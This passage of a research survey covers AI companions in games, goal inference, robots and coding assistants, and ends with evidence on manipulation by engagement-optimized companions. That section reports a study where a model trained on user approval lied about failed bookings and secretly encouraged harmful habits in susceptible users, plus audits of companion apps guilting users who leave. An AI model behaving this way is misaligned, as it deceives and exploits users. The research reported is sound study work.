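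Relying on speech is a sensible choice for a shooter. A player with a microphone can remove most of the companion's uncertainty in a second or two, which is much less trouble than a wrong guess. Speech works less well for players who are too busy to talk, don't want to, or, like many newcomers, don't know what to ask for. *LeagueBot* (2026), a study of a voice companion for beginners at the competitive game *League of Legends*, notes that little research has tested such companions in fast games.

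Krafton has programs that predict what players will do without players stating their plans. In his July talk, Seong described software for tournament broadcasts that forecasts each team's route, its next fight and its chance of winning. When three teams remain, the software can estimate which one has the advantage instead of giving each a one-in-three chance. A companion could use a similar forecast to infer where its partner was probably heading. Seong presented the software and Ally as separate projects, and named a model that combines vision and speech as the next step.

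### What studios could learn from their own records

Krafton and Tencent have far more data on people playing with companions than any laboratory has. Krafton compared versions of Ally in live tests with surveys, and Tencent recorded players' verdicts on individual orders. But most of their published results concern how much people liked the product or how accurately it followed instructions.

Game studios could test the value of memory fairly easily. The survey recommends keeping the starting conditions and the underlying model the same and changing only what the system knows about the player. Krafton could switch off Ally's memory in a random half of matches and see whether players had to repeat themselves more often. A stricter test would give some companions a plausible but generic player profile, to check whether players simply enjoy a teammate that seems to remember them.

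The records also show how players respond to unrequested help. If Ally brings a rifle that nobody asked for, the player can pick it up, ignore it or tell Ally to stop. Comparing those responses with what players do when Ally waits for a request would show whether its guesses save them effort. Researchers would still need surveys to find out whether players wanted that effort saved, since some people enjoy searching for a good rifle.

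To avoid the bias of self-selected testers, a studio could offer the companion to a random half of its players and compare everyone in the two halves, including those who turned the offer down. It should follow them for months and publish how many stopped using the companion. Time spent in the game would be the easiest result to report but hard to interpret, because people may play longer if the companion helps them, if they have grown attached to it, or if its mistakes make every match take longer.

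## Interviews and surveys: what players want from help

A game's log can record that a player closed a companion's window, but researchers usually have to ask the player why. In *Oops, Not Now*, Li, Maram and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten people who had tried PEARL, an assistant for a puzzle game called Parallel. The game teaches parallel programming, in which several processes run at once and can interfere with each other. Arrows represent the processes, and the player places and links signals and semaphores, which make one arrow wait for another.

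The game sets a goal for every level, so PEARL did not have to infer it. Each time the player made a new link, PEARL searched 133 expert notes on good and bad moves. It then looked for boards by earlier players that included a recommended move and differed from the current board in as few links as possible. A language model turned the results into a comment, which PEARL displayed with pictures of those boards. There was no minimum gap between comments, but players could switch off these automatic comments in a sidebar.

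All ten participants had a computer science degree. Each played one level for 20 minutes with PEARL and another for 20 minutes with Community, an older tool that shows other players' solutions and leaves the player to interpret them. Most preferred Community, and at least five minimized or abandoned PEARL while playing. Average frustration was 56.5 with PEARL and 43.2 with Community, although overall workload was about the same.

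Four people objected to the interruptions. One complained that PEARL responded to every change, even unfinished ones. Another said it gave the answer before they asked. They rarely objected to the advice itself, and two of the four were among the participants who found PEARL a useful addition to Community. Li and colleagues compare the problem to Clippy, the animated paperclip that used to offer unwanted help in Microsoft Office.

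Three participants also found the comments generic or repetitive, and one lost trust in PEARL after reading a comment about a piece they had already removed. The two tools looked and worked differently, so the study can't show how much of the frustration came from the interruptions. A fairer test would give everyone PEARL and switch off the automatic comments for half.

From the interviews, Li and colleagues drew seven themes about what players want from AI help:

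- PEARL's design already addressed three of them: feedback on why an attempt failed, a connection between the player's moves and the programming concepts behind them, and visual support.
- Two needed a better way of delivering the help. Players wanted it on demand, and they liked the idea of questions that guide them towards an answer, but found PEARL's questions too generic.
- Two remained open problems: leaving players in charge of their own decisions, and putting them in touch with real people instead of only the boards that others had left behind.

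The right amount of help also changed during play. One participant wanted a full explanation when far from a solution, but only a hint when close to one.

### Waiting until the player stops

Players may welcome help they haven't asked for if it comes during a pause. Luo, Caetano and colleagues (2026) studied this in *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* with Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides cars out of the way to free a red one. They divided 66 people into three equal groups. One group had no help, and another could press a button to have a program make some moves. In the third, players chose before each puzzle how long they had to be idle before the program stepped in and how many moves it would make. Any action by the player reset the timer.

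Players began each puzzle with $3. They lost one cent per second, plus five cents for each move the program made to help them. Their bonus at the end was the average amount they had left. The program took up to a second per move, so each move cost up to six cents. Help was worth buying only when a player would otherwise have needed about six seconds to make the same progress. Many players bought more help than was worthwhile. The three groups made similar progress, but people without help had significantly more money left than those with the timer.

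The timer group rated the program's helpfulness at 5.0 out of 7, and the button group rated it at 4.1. The difference was significant only after the researchers adjusted for how much help people had used or how far they had got, and the type of help could have affected both. The comments are more informative. Some people with the timer liked that the program stepped in when they were stuck. Two people with the button wished the program would do that, while one person with the timer would have preferred a button.

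PEARL spoke just after players had done something, whereas the timer went off only after they had stopped. Players had also chosen the timer's settings themselves, and the experiment doesn't show which difference mattered more.

### Help that waits for a request

The assistant in *Talking-to-Build* acted only on request. The study compared two ways of telling a program what to build in Minecraft. In one, players typed fixed commands with coordinates, dimensions and materials. In the other, they described what they wanted in ordinary language, and GPT-4 Turbo turned the description into commands. Thirty people completed six tasks with each interface. Three were simple, such as placing a block or changing the weather, and three were complex, such as building a small structure. The table shows average ratings, with 4 as the highest possible score for game experience:

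| | Fixed commands | Ordinary language |
|---|---|---|
| Game experience, simple tasks | 3.07 | 3.52 |
| Game experience, complex tasks | 2.93 | 3.20 |
| Usability, simple tasks | 2.58 | 3.12 |
| Usability, complex tasks | 2.47 | 2.58 |

Using ordinary language significantly improved the overall game experience. It made simple tasks significantly easier but offered little usability advantage for complex ones. Players complained that the assistant struggled with requests that had several steps or depended on location, such as a request for a pool in front of the house. They wanted a way to redo its work and wanted it to check what they meant when a request was unclear.

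The paper also concludes that the language interface improved players' performance, but the evidence for this is weak. The researchers counted inputs and measured time, but didn't measure whether people built the right thing. Players gave 12.3 commands per session in ordinary language, compared with 8.7 using fixed commands, and the ordinary-language sessions were about a fifth longer. The researchers interpret this as greater engagement, but players often had to retry requests because of delays, so some of the extra commands were probably repeats.

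A program placed the blocks in both conditions, so the study compares two ways of giving orders and can't show whether players would rather have built by hand.

### Who gets the credit

Luo and colleagues also asked the 22 people who had solved Rush Hour without help what kind of help they would have liked. Fifteen wanted small nudges, often just a single move. One said hints would take away the satisfaction of solving the puzzle, and another wanted to make more than 80% of the moves to feel accomplished.

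*Support Autonomy* (Choong, Cmentowski and colleagues, 2025) looked at this more closely using Joker, a strategy game designed so that nobody would already know it. Players combine pairs of playing cards to create units on a chessboard. Twenty people played it once unaided and once with a program that suggested a pair of cards at the start of each turn. In interviews, 18 said they wanted to rely on their own abilities, and 15 wanted to choose whether to have suggestions at all. Some felt they didn't really deserve a win if they had used the program's advice. Fourteen saw losing as a normal part of learning the game.

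Yet 12 of the 20 said that as new players they preferred the version with suggestions, and four preferred the one without. These answers are compatible because everyone saw the suggestions as temporary support that should disappear once they knew the game.

The suggestions may not have been very good. People won eight of 20 games with them and four of 20 without, but they lost eight of the nine games in which they followed every suggestion. This may be partly because players who lost quickly had fewer suggestions to ignore. Players might trust a stronger adviser more and feel even less responsible for winning.

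Winning with an AI teammate doesn't guarantee satisfaction. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) describes 21 games of chess in which a person and an AI shared one side. One partner, the "brain", names the type of piece to move, and the other, the "hand", chooses the move. The teams won 13 games and lost four, but average satisfaction was 2.72, slightly below the neutral score of 3. The paper concludes that all the participants were dissatisfied, but the ratings varied too widely to support that. People played the hand for 609 moves and the brain for 558, so as a group they had no strong preference for either role.

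Help can be more welcome when a game is too hard to enjoy. In *LeagueBot*, 33 beginners at *League of Legends* played with a voice companion that gave advice and encouragement. The game has 171 playable characters, and strangers may blame a newcomer for a loss. With the companion, the beginners felt less tense and found the game less demanding. The help probably didn't remove much challenge that they enjoyed.

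### When the goal is to do it oneself

These findings pose a problem for a companion that infers what a player is trying to make and then helps make it. The companion can guess the goal correctly and still spoil the game by reaching it for the player. In the virtual-reality puzzle study, Zhang and colleagues argue that productivity software should minimize effort, but that effort is part of the value of a game.

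An assistance game can include this preference, because its reward can depend on who acts as well as on the result. A designer could add two penalties to the reward from the Minecraft building game:

R = d(s) − d(s′) − w × (blocks placed by the companion) − k × (interruptions)

Here *d* is again the number of actions left, *w* is how much the player minds the companion placing a block for them, and *k* is the penalty for each interruption.

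Suppose a player in a puzzle game makes 20 links and gets stuck after two of the 20. A comment is worth 4 points if the player is stuck and nothing otherwise, and each interruption subtracts *k* = 1 point. An assistant that comments on every link scores 2 × 4 − 20 = −12, while one that comments only when the player is stuck scores 2 × 4 − 2 = 6. If the assistant isn't sure, it should comment when the probability that the player is stuck is above 1/4, the same kind of threshold as in the rule for acting, asking or waiting. A more realistic model would make *k* higher when the player is in the middle of a move.

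The other penalty, *w*, can make a correct block unhelpful. For a player who just wants a finished house, *w* is 0 and a correct block from the companion earns 1 point, but for a player who wants to build the house, *w* might be 2, so the same block loses a point. If the companion thinks there is a probability *p* that the player wants to build, placing a correct block is worth 1 − 2p on average. This is negative when *p* is above one half, so the companion shouldn't place the block, even if it is certain where the block belongs.

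The companion would still have to find out which kind of player it has, and ordinary moves may not reveal this. Someone who wants a house and someone who wants to build one may lay the same first blocks, in which case Bayes' rule leaves *p* unchanged. How the player responds to help is better evidence, but a companion can easily misread it. If a player broke a correct block the companion had placed, just to place it themselves, AssistanceZero would probably treat the block as a mistake and assign less probability to a correct guess about the house. It could interpret the move correctly only if its possible goals included "build it myself."

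It is simpler to let the player choose, as the Rush Hour timer did. But a player's preference can change, as it did for the Parallel player who needed less help near the solution, so a companion shouldn't treat one choice as permanent.

### How common these views are

Interviews with ten or twenty people are good for learning why help fails. One player reading about a piece no longer on the board is enough to reveal a fault in PEARL. Choong and colleagues learned little new from their last interviews, so they had probably heard the main reasons that people like their participants would give.

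The number of people who gave each reason is much less informative. If five of ten randomly chosen players abandoned an assistant, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all players who would abandon it would be about 19% to 81%. The participants also weren't chosen at random. PEARL's testers all had computer science degrees, and 19 of the 20 people who played Joker were students.

Larger surveys can also mislead, because answers depend heavily on the question. *It depends on where AI is used* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 310 questionnaires in which Chinese players explained their views on eight uses of AI in games. For adjusting a game's difficulty to suit the player, 34.5% of the usable answers mentioned less frustration as a benefit, while only 1.7% mentioned a lower sense of achievement. In the Joker study, 18 of 20 people wanted to rely on their own abilities, but they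 had just played with a program that suggested moves, and they discussed it for an average of 17 minutes. People who write a short answer online may leave out concerns they would raise in an interview. Neither figure is a good estimate of how many players care about earning a win, and Hsu and colleagues make no claim about how common the views are among players in general.

The market research company Quantic Foundry found that 85% of its respondents had a negative attitude to generative AI in video games, and 63% chose the most negative option, GamesMarket reported. The company surveyed people who had looked at their gamer profiles and agreed to answer more questions. They were judging generative AI as a whole, which includes artwork as well as teammates. The answers Hsu and colleagues collected varied a lot between uses of AI. For AI-driven characters, 64.7% mentioned greater immersion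 or presence, and only 3.7% complained of a lack of emotion. For AI-generated art, 12.7% complained that it lacked authenticity or emotion, and 15.3% that it lacked creativity.

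## How far game results carry over to assistance in the real world

A household robot or a coding assistant faces the same basic problem as a Minecraft companion, since it has to work out what somebody wants and help without getting in the way. But games make the problem easier in at least six ways:

| What games provide | Studies that rely on it most | How daily life differs |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed goal with a clear end state | The Minecraft building game (a finished grid of blocks) and the household tests (a list of objects and places) | Tidying a home never ends, and people change their minds |
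| A score | Cooking games, which count soups | Nobody keeps score at a family dinner |
| A small set of actions | Cooking games, with six actions per cook | A robot has to choose where and how hard to grip |
| A visible world | Cooking and building games, where the program reads exact positions from the game's data | Cupboards hide things, and cameras mistake one object for another |
| Cheap reversal of errors | The building game, where players correct the companion by breaking a block | A broken glass stays broken, and a sent email stays sent |
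| One person to serve | Nearly every study | People who share a home want different things |

Some game studies relax one of these assumptions, but they usually keep most of the others. For example, *OvercookedV2* hides part of the kitchen from each cook, and Sheng and Paleja added a second person.

### When a wrong guess costs more

Under the threshold rule, an assistant may act on a guess when its confidence p is greater than c/(g + c), where g is the number of actions that right help saves and c is the number that wrong help adds. If right help saves four actions, the assistant needs more than 60% confidence when wrong help adds six actions, and more than 96% when it adds 96.

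A companion with a higher threshold can still help. In the rectangle example, the companion's confidence passed 60% after one block and 96% after three, so a more careful companion only has to watch two more moves.

Overconfidence is a bigger problem. Suppose an assistant reports 96% confidence but is right only 80% of the time. When a mistake costs six actions, it still saves the user an average of

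0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 6 = 2 actions

each time it acts. When a mistake costs 96 actions, the same assistant loses the user 16. A game study would find this assistant helpful and give no warning of the harm it could do elsewhere. The Minecraft reward is especially forgiving, with a threshold of just 50%.

### From simulation to physical robots

A robot may know exactly what to do and still make a physical mistake, such as dropping a plate. Several recent studies measured this problem without a human partner, and success rates fell by very different amounts. *RESET* (2026) ran the same programs unchanged on four physical robots. Success fell from 97% to 91%, 96% to 95% and 80% to 76% on the three robots with fixed bases, but from 84% to 33% on a humanoid.

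In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), every control program did better in simulation than on the real robot, by 9 to 31 percentage points, but comparisons between programs carried over. Simulated training data can also improve real performance. In *RoboCasa365* (2026), adding simulated data to 140 real demonstrations raised a robot arm's success rate on four tasks in a real kitchen from 61.8% to 79.8%.

*Leave It Better Than Found* (2026) is closer to the cooperative games. It trained two small wheeled robots to cooperate in simulation, then ran them unchanged in 20 physical trials in which one robot had to reposition a box that stood in for a table. That robot often needed several attempts, partly because the real floor had more friction than the simulated one. The other robot drove almost exactly as it had in simulation.

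Robots that work with people must also understand their partner. In *MOSAIC* (2024), two robots and a person cooked six recipes together, and the person could give vague instructions, interrupt or add jobs. The robots completed 91.6% of the jobs, but only 41 of 60 trials finished without an error. If failures are independent, a robot with that success rate would complete four jobs in a row only about 70% of the time.

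Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, took goal inference from a simulated cooking task to a physical robot. Pancakes and muffins both begin with mixing batter, so watching the person at that stage reveals little. The robot therefore looks for actions that lead to a situation where different goals call for different next moves. It scores each situation by

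M = Σ D(moves expected for goal *i*, moves expected for goal *j*)

where the sum covers every pair of goals and D measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ. M is low while both cooks would be stirring and high once one would reach for a pan and the other for a muffin tin. The robot balances this information against progress on the meal.

The method inferred goals earlier and more accurately than the methods it was compared with. But it kept several of a game's simplifications: the robot received a list of possible goals, the person never switched goals, and the two took turns.

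The pilot study in *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* also used a physical robot arm. Five graduate students each worked with the arm to build a small structure from nine pieces, and the student and the robot each had only their own side's view of the target design. A rule-based program rejected any placement that would overlap another piece or lack support, so the language model's mistakes could not make the arm attempt impossible movements.

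In simple tasks, choosing what to do may not be the main source of error. In *Learning to Plan in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026), 12 adults searched for a coloured cup or ball with a robot, and 96% of 75 trials succeeded. The robot gave 46 unsuitable responses to 469 inputs. Only about seven of these came from the trained policy, and most of the others came from perception errors or from what the person did.

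### PARTNR: a helper that slowed people down

The largest test of household cooperation still takes place mainly in simulation. In *PARTNR*, Chang, Chhablani and colleagues (2024) used language models to write 100,000 tasks, such as moving all the dirty plates to the sink, for 60 simulated houses. A simulated Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, works with a person. Both know the instruction, so the robot has to divide the work and keep track of its partner, but it doesn't have to infer the overall goal.

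With a language model playing the person, the researchers removed the simulator's conveniences one at a time:

| What the robot uses | Tasks completed | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect skills and exact data on objects it has found | 73% | 3,295 |
| Learned skills and exact data | 57% | 6,495 |
| Learned skills and its own perception | 30% | 12,491 |

The method's success rate fell by more than half before it was run on a physical robot. The language model often failed to recover when the robot didn't pick something up, or when the robot's perception system mistook a shelf for a table.

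Chang and colleagues also recruited 129 people to play the human character:

| Team | Tasks completed | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 93% | 3,047 |
| Two people | 93% | 2,370 |
| Person and robot, large language model | 91% | 4,268 |
| Person and robot, smaller fine-tuned model | 92% | 3,443 |

People compensated for the robot's mistakes, so the success rate hardly fell, but they would have finished sooner without the robot. The fine-tuned model still did 26% of the work, which could be worth some delay to someone who cares more about saving effort than time.

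Meta's *Advancing machine intelligence through human-centered research* (2025) announced that its model made people 24% more efficient than the best existing models did. That figure matches the gap between the two robot helpers in the table. By the same measure, people with the better helper still needed 13% more steps than people working alone.

Meta also said it had successfully deployed the model on a physical Spot. heise's *Meta Partnr* describes a demonstration at Meta's Paris office, where Spot had to collect a plush pineapple. An employee moved the toy just before the robot reached it, and Spot searched again, found it and carried it to the right place. Meta paid the reporter's travel costs. The demonstration shows that the robot could recover from one unexpected change, but neither account gives a success rate, so any drop in performance from the simulated Spot to the real one is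 unknown.

Nearly two years after the original paper, *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (2026) still used perfect skills and exact object data to study how PARTNR agents share information. This is a sensible way to study coordination by itself, but the resulting success rates are weak evidence of what a robot could do in someone's home.

### Robots that act without being asked

*Robots That Take Initiative* sorts robot assistance into three levels by what the robot lacks:

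- At level 0, the robot knows the goal and how the person will act.
- At level 1, it knows the goal but not how the person will pursue it.
- At level 2, it knows neither, and has to decide for itself what would help.

Cooking companions work at level 1. The Minecraft companion is close to level 2, but it only helps with a building the player has begun. A household robot at level 2 might also prepare for a task the person hasn't started, for example by putting out a bowl before breakfast.

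The framework compares a day with the robot to the same day without it. The robot's contribution is the extra value of the goals people achieve, minus any extra effort. It can help by saving people work or by freeing time for something they would otherwise have missed, and it does harm when they have to undo what it did.

Earlier studies tested such robots offline, by replaying a record of a person's day and checking whether the robot's moves matched it. If the robot puts a cereal bowl in the wrong place, the recording doesn't change. In the new test, a language model plays a person who can accept the move, undo it or take the bowl somewhere else. The robot also retrains every five days on records that include its own mistakes.

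The table compares two earlier methods, the paper's method (GAP) and an oracle that knows what the person will do next. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the robot makes unwanted moves or misses useful ones. Net actions saved are the actions the person could skip minus those they had to undo, as a share of a normal day's actions. Disrupted actions are those that became harder because the robot had put something in the wrong place.

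| Method | F1 offline | F1 with a responsive user | Net actions saved | Actions disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLaTe-PRO | 0.634 | 0.216 | 2.1% | 18.1% |
| STREAK | 0.677 | 0.002 | −159.9% | 10.6% |
| GAP | – | 0.388 | 17.7% | 11.7% |
| Oracle | – | 0.617 | 44.4% | 8.2% |

STREAK looked slightly better than SLaTe-PRO offline, but it created far more work than it saved once the user could respond.

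GAP groups past actions into goals, such as making breakfast, and learns the usual steps for each. It tracks several possible current goals and predicts which goals may come next. It acts only when it is confident enough and nothing else needs to happen to the object first. It also learns which moves the person tends to accept, and waits a while after a rejection.

GAP saves 17.7 actions in every 100 and disrupts 11.7, so whether it helps overall depends on how much extra work each disruption causes. If each one adds more than about one and a half actions, the robot does more harm than good. Searching the kitchen for a bowl could easily take that much effort.

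GPT-4o mini, an old model, played the responsive user in three simulated households, and its goals stayed almost the same whatever the robot did. Real people might adapt better, or switch the robot off. The test is therefore strong evidence against offline evaluation but weak evidence that GAP would help in a real home.

### Sharing control of a robot arm

An assistant's wrong guesses can also do less harm if the person stays in control. In shared autonomy, a person steers a robot, often with a joystick, while a program adds movements towards the goal it has inferred. Fu, Xu and colleagues applied this to household jobs in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), without giving the robot a fixed list of goals.

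A language model looks at a description of the scene and proposes goals, such as opening the oven. It makes many proposals in parallel, and the program stops considering new ones when

1 − (goals proposed only once / all proposals) ≥ 0.95

A model proposes goals the person might have, and the program gives each one a probability. The program raises a goal's probability when the person moves the joystick in the direction the robot would move to achieve it. The list of goals changes as the task develops, so after the oven is opened, the model may propose putting food inside.

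The robot starts to help when one goal's probability exceeds 0.8. Its movement is then

0.1 × robot's suggestion + 0.9 × person's input

so the person can always override it. If the joystick movements fit none of the goals, the program gives full control back. By the threshold rule, waiting for 80% makes sense when a mistake costs four times what right help gains. The weak assistance probably makes mistakes cheaper than that, so the robot may be more cautious than it needs to be.

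Twelve people tried the system on a physical arm, and 11 preferred it to the alternatives, which included steering the arm without help. On tasks it had not prepared for, the robot learned from each person's movements and reached a 100% success rate by the third attempt. Another system, SAPS, succeeded about 67% of the time even though people had told it their goal aloud, since a robot that knows the goal may still be unable to carry out the task.

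With the new system, users succeeded about as often and took about as long as when they steered the arm unaided, but they had to use the joystick less. The researchers had put printed markers on the objects so that recognition errors would not affect the comparison. The study therefore supports the method of inferring goals and sharing control, but it does not show that the system could do this in an ordinary, cluttered kitchen.

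### Chat and coding assistants

Software avoids the problem of gripping a cup, and a program can read a document as exactly as it reads a game. Laidlaw and colleagues proposed training chat assistants as follows:

- The moves are messages, and the state of the game is the conversation so far.
- The hidden goal is a written description of a task, drawn from a large collection.
- A language model plays the user, perhaps after further training on real conversations.
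- Another language model reads the task description and judges whether the conversation completed it.

For a coding assistant, the goal could be a set of tests that the finished program has to pass. Hiding some tests from the simulated user would reward the assistant for finding bugs the user would miss.

The proposal is meant to replace reinforcement learning from human feedback. That method usually rewards a single response, so an assistant has little reason to ask a question now to do better later. It can also reward an answer that only looks right. In the proposed game, an assistant that fooled the user would earn no reward if the judge noticed that the task was unfinished.

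This moves part of the problem to the judge, which the assistant could learn to fool instead. The simulated user is another weakness, because a language model that has just read a clear task description may give much clearer answers than a person who is still deciding what they want.

No published trial appears to have tested the full proposal with real users. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built an assistant that decides when to ask questions, and Ma and colleagues built one that tracks changing goals, but both teams used language models to simulate the users.

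The coding assistant of Ellis and colleagues, which writes the predictable part of a program without inferring the goal, has been tested with people and in simulation. A simulated programmer succeeded more than twice as often with the assistant's smallest version as with the strongest alternative. The same language model, Gemma 3, generated the training examples and simulated the programmer, which could have helped the assistant. But the method also beat the alternatives when a different model simulated the programmer.

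The researchers used a separate score for how much work the simulated programmer had to do. A wrong program scores 0, and a correct one scores

0.999^(0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written)

A token is a word or part of one. Reading 500 tokens of suggestions and writing 200 gives a score of 0.86, while reading 2,000 and writing only 50 gives 0.80. An assistant can therefore lose points by suggesting too much, even if it saves typing. The researchers chose the weights, so the score reflects their judgement of how tiring it is to read code.

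In the study with 18 people, the new coding assistant made about 208 suggestions per person, and people accepted 8.08% of them, or about 17 each. The rival assistant made about 333 per person, and people accepted 6.18%, or about 21 each. The new assistant's suggestions were also about half as long. People still preferred it, which suggests that they valued fewer interruptions more than extra code. These measures don't show whether people solved the problems faster with the new assistant.

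Both acceptance rates are low compared with the rates of about 20% to 34% that *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (2024) cites for tools from Meta, Google and GitHub. The rates are not directly comparable because Ellis and colleagues used a small model and competition problems, and their result may not hold for a stronger assistant in everyday programming.

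The simulated programmer was also a poor guide to how much the assistant should write. In simulation, the researchers let the assistant suggest a continuation only if its whole text had at least an 80% probability. For the study with people, they chose a setting that allowed probabilities as low as about 6%, because participants in a pilot tended to prefer it.

### Do games isolate the hard part?

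One view is that games remove distractions such as grip and camera noise and leave the most important problem, understanding another person. *HARP-Bench* (2026), which tests simulated robots on 37 tasks near an active person, supports this view. A hand-built expert program succeeded 99% of the time with full information, but only 48% when it didn't know what the person intended. In PARTNR, one language model controlling both partners needed 2,298 steps, while two models that couldn't read each other's plans needed 3,295. Some learned skills also carry over to new settings, as in the 100 kitchens that no companion had trained in. MindZero's helper sped up real students after training only with simulated people.

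The opposing view is that researchers keep whichever method scores best in a game, and that method may depend on the game's peculiarities. The original Overcooked kitchens are the clearest case, since *OvercookedV2* found that they mostly tested whether agents could handle unfamiliar situations. *HARP-Bench* also supports this view, since its best learned program succeeded only 19% of the time, far less often than the expert that didn't know the person's intentions. Inferring intent therefore can't be the only difficulty. SAPS failed a third of the time even though it knew the goal.

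These views differ on what an improvement in a game predicts. To support the first, researchers could rank several assistants in a game, then have people use the same assistants on a robot or in everyday software. If the ranking stays the same, games are useful for choosing methods even if success rates fall. *SO-101 Bench* found this for robots working alone. The researchers would also need to test each assistant with its goal inference switched off, to check that the inference is what helps. The pilot study with the robot arm made this comparison and found a benefit, but with only five people.

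The second view would gain support if the methods' ranking changed, or if a simple rule such as "always ask first" worked as well as the method that won the game. STREAK's collapse is such a result, although it happened between two simulations. When the simulated user followed a script instead of responding to the robot, STREAK again scored slightly higher than SLaTe-PRO. Which method scored higher depended on whether the simulated user could react, so a convincing test needs real users who can ignore the assistant, undo its work or turn it off.

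## Companions optimized for engagement: the evidence on manipulation

Researchers have mostly rewarded game companions for making soups, placing blocks correctly or saving steps. Studios, however, earn money from purchases, subscriptions or advertising, which tend to rise with engagement, meaning how long or how often people play, or how much they spend. If a studio trained a companion to increase engagement, the companion's skill at working out what a player wants could serve the studio at the player's expense.

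Most of the evidence on manipulation by AI companions comes from apps such as Replika and Character.AI, where people chat with an AI friend or partner. Unlike a game teammate's match, these conversations have no set end, and they are the whole product.

### When influence becomes manipulation

A companion that makes a game more fun will probably keep people playing longer, and that isn't a fault. Manipulation therefore needs a narrower definition than increasing playtime.

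One test for manipulation is whether the player would still accept the companion's influence after learning how it works and why the companion uses it. A player who asked the companion to nag them about a daily quest would, but few players would accept a companion that invents an emergency whenever they open the exit menu.

A competing test for manipulation is whether the influence bypasses the player's judgement. For example, "Your friends are joining in ten minutes" gives the player a reason to stay, if it is true, whereas "You're leaving already?" only makes leaving awkward.

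The two tests can disagree. Suppose a companion mentions the player's friends only when the player is about to quit, and doesn't say when those friends have gone to bed. Everything it says is true and relevant, so it arguably passes the second test, but many players would object if they knew how it chose what to mention. In a horror game, a companion's scream frightens the player before they have judged anything, so it arguably fails the second test, but the player bought the game for that fright. The endorsement test seems to give the better answer in both cases. However, its answer depends on when the player is asked, since a player who has grown attached to a companion may endorse the tactics that caused the attachment.

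Some definitions also require harm. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes dark patterns (manipulative interfaces) as exploiting psychological biases to steer people into detrimental actions they would not otherwise take. By that standard, even a very sneaky trick hardly counts if it only wastes a minute of the player's time.

### How knowing the goal can work against the player

Suppose a companion can help a stuck player in two ways. It can explain the whole puzzle, which is worth 10 points to the player, who then plays for 20 more minutes. Or it can explain half, which is worth 6 points, and the player stays for 60 minutes. If the companion's objective adds *m* points for every minute, the scores are 10 + 20*m* for the full explanation and 6 + 60*m* for the partial one:

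| Value of a minute (*m*) | Full explanation | Partial explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 |
| 0.05 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.2 | 14 | 18 |

When *m*, the value of each minute, is above 0.1, the companion chooses the less helpful action. Training would produce this behavior without anyone programming the companion to hold back, because the less helpful action scores higher. A smaller *m* ensures the more helpful choice only if these are the only two options. If another response was also worth 6 points but kept the player for 120 minutes, the companion would choose it whenever *m* was above 0.04.

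Better goal inference makes exploitation more profitable. Say that holding back keeps the player for 60 minutes only if the companion withholds the part the player cares about, and that otherwise the player leaves after 20. If the companion identifies that part with probability *p*, the expected stay is 20 + 40*p* minutes, and holding back pays when

*m* > 0.1/*p*

A companion that guesses between two parts needs *m* to be above 0.2, while one that always knows which one the player wants needs it to be above only 0.1. A companion that can infer which wall the player wants can use that ability either to build the wall or to choose it as the one to leave unfinished.

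In an assistance game, the player's reward is the only one, so minutes played carry no weight (*m* = 0). This is the basis for the claim that such games remove incentives for deception. But a studio can still select for minutes played without changing the reward, by trying out several companions and keeping the one with the best retention figures.

### Language models trained to please their users

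*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tests what happens when a language model is trained on its users' approval. Carroll also led the 2019 Overcooked study.

They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the model talked with simulated users, who rated its replies. The program picked out the best- and worst-rated conversations and trained the model to write more like the former and less like the latter. Other language models played the users, starting from about 128,000 opening situations of four kinds:

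- A user describes a problem such as gambling or drinking and wants encouragement to continue.
- A user wants to book a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see.
- A user is wondering whether to try something harmful for the first time.
- A user asks a political question that reveals their own opinion.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings. The booking assistant, for example, learned to report failed bookings as successful. It also learned to talk people out of the trip, which let it avoid admitting the error.

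In the first situation, Williams and colleagues then made only some users "gameable", meaning that these users rewarded the model for encouraging the harmful habit. The rest rewarded sound advice. Even when just 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognize them from their background descriptions and encouraged the habit in them, while still advising everyone else properly. Some descriptions hinted that the user was gullible, but the result held without such hints.

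This kind of targeting is hard to catch. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and a model misbehaves with all of them and nobody else. An inspector who reads 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language didn't reveal the problem either, since the models trained with 2% gameable users scored about the same as before training.

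The researchers tried two remedies. Mixing in ordinary safety training did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up three quarters of the data, though it improved scores on the standard tests. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations before training worked better in some situations. But with the booking assistant, the filtering replaced the lies with more attempts to steer users away from booking, and those attempts are harder to spot.

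All the users were simulated, and the researchers chose situations in which harmful replies would earn the most approval, so the experiment shows what this kind of training can produce but not how often it would do so in a real product. The training also rewarded approval rather than playing time, and attempts to train over conversations of up to ten turns were unstable and did not increase the harm. The study therefore provides little evidence about a companion that plans over weeks to keep somebody coming back.

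Game companions already collect the kinds of information needed to exploit players, such as players' ratings of Tencent's F.A.C.U.L. and the personal details that Krafton's PUBG Ally remembers. Neither company has described training a companion to do this.

### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied the moment when people try to leave a chatbot conversation. They first checked whether people say goodbye, and found farewells in between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations across three sets of real conversations. The share was higher in longer conversations.

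They then audited six popular apps. GPT-4o, playing the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and announced that it was leaving. Two of the researchers judged whether the reply was manipulative. They did this 200 times per app:

| App | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

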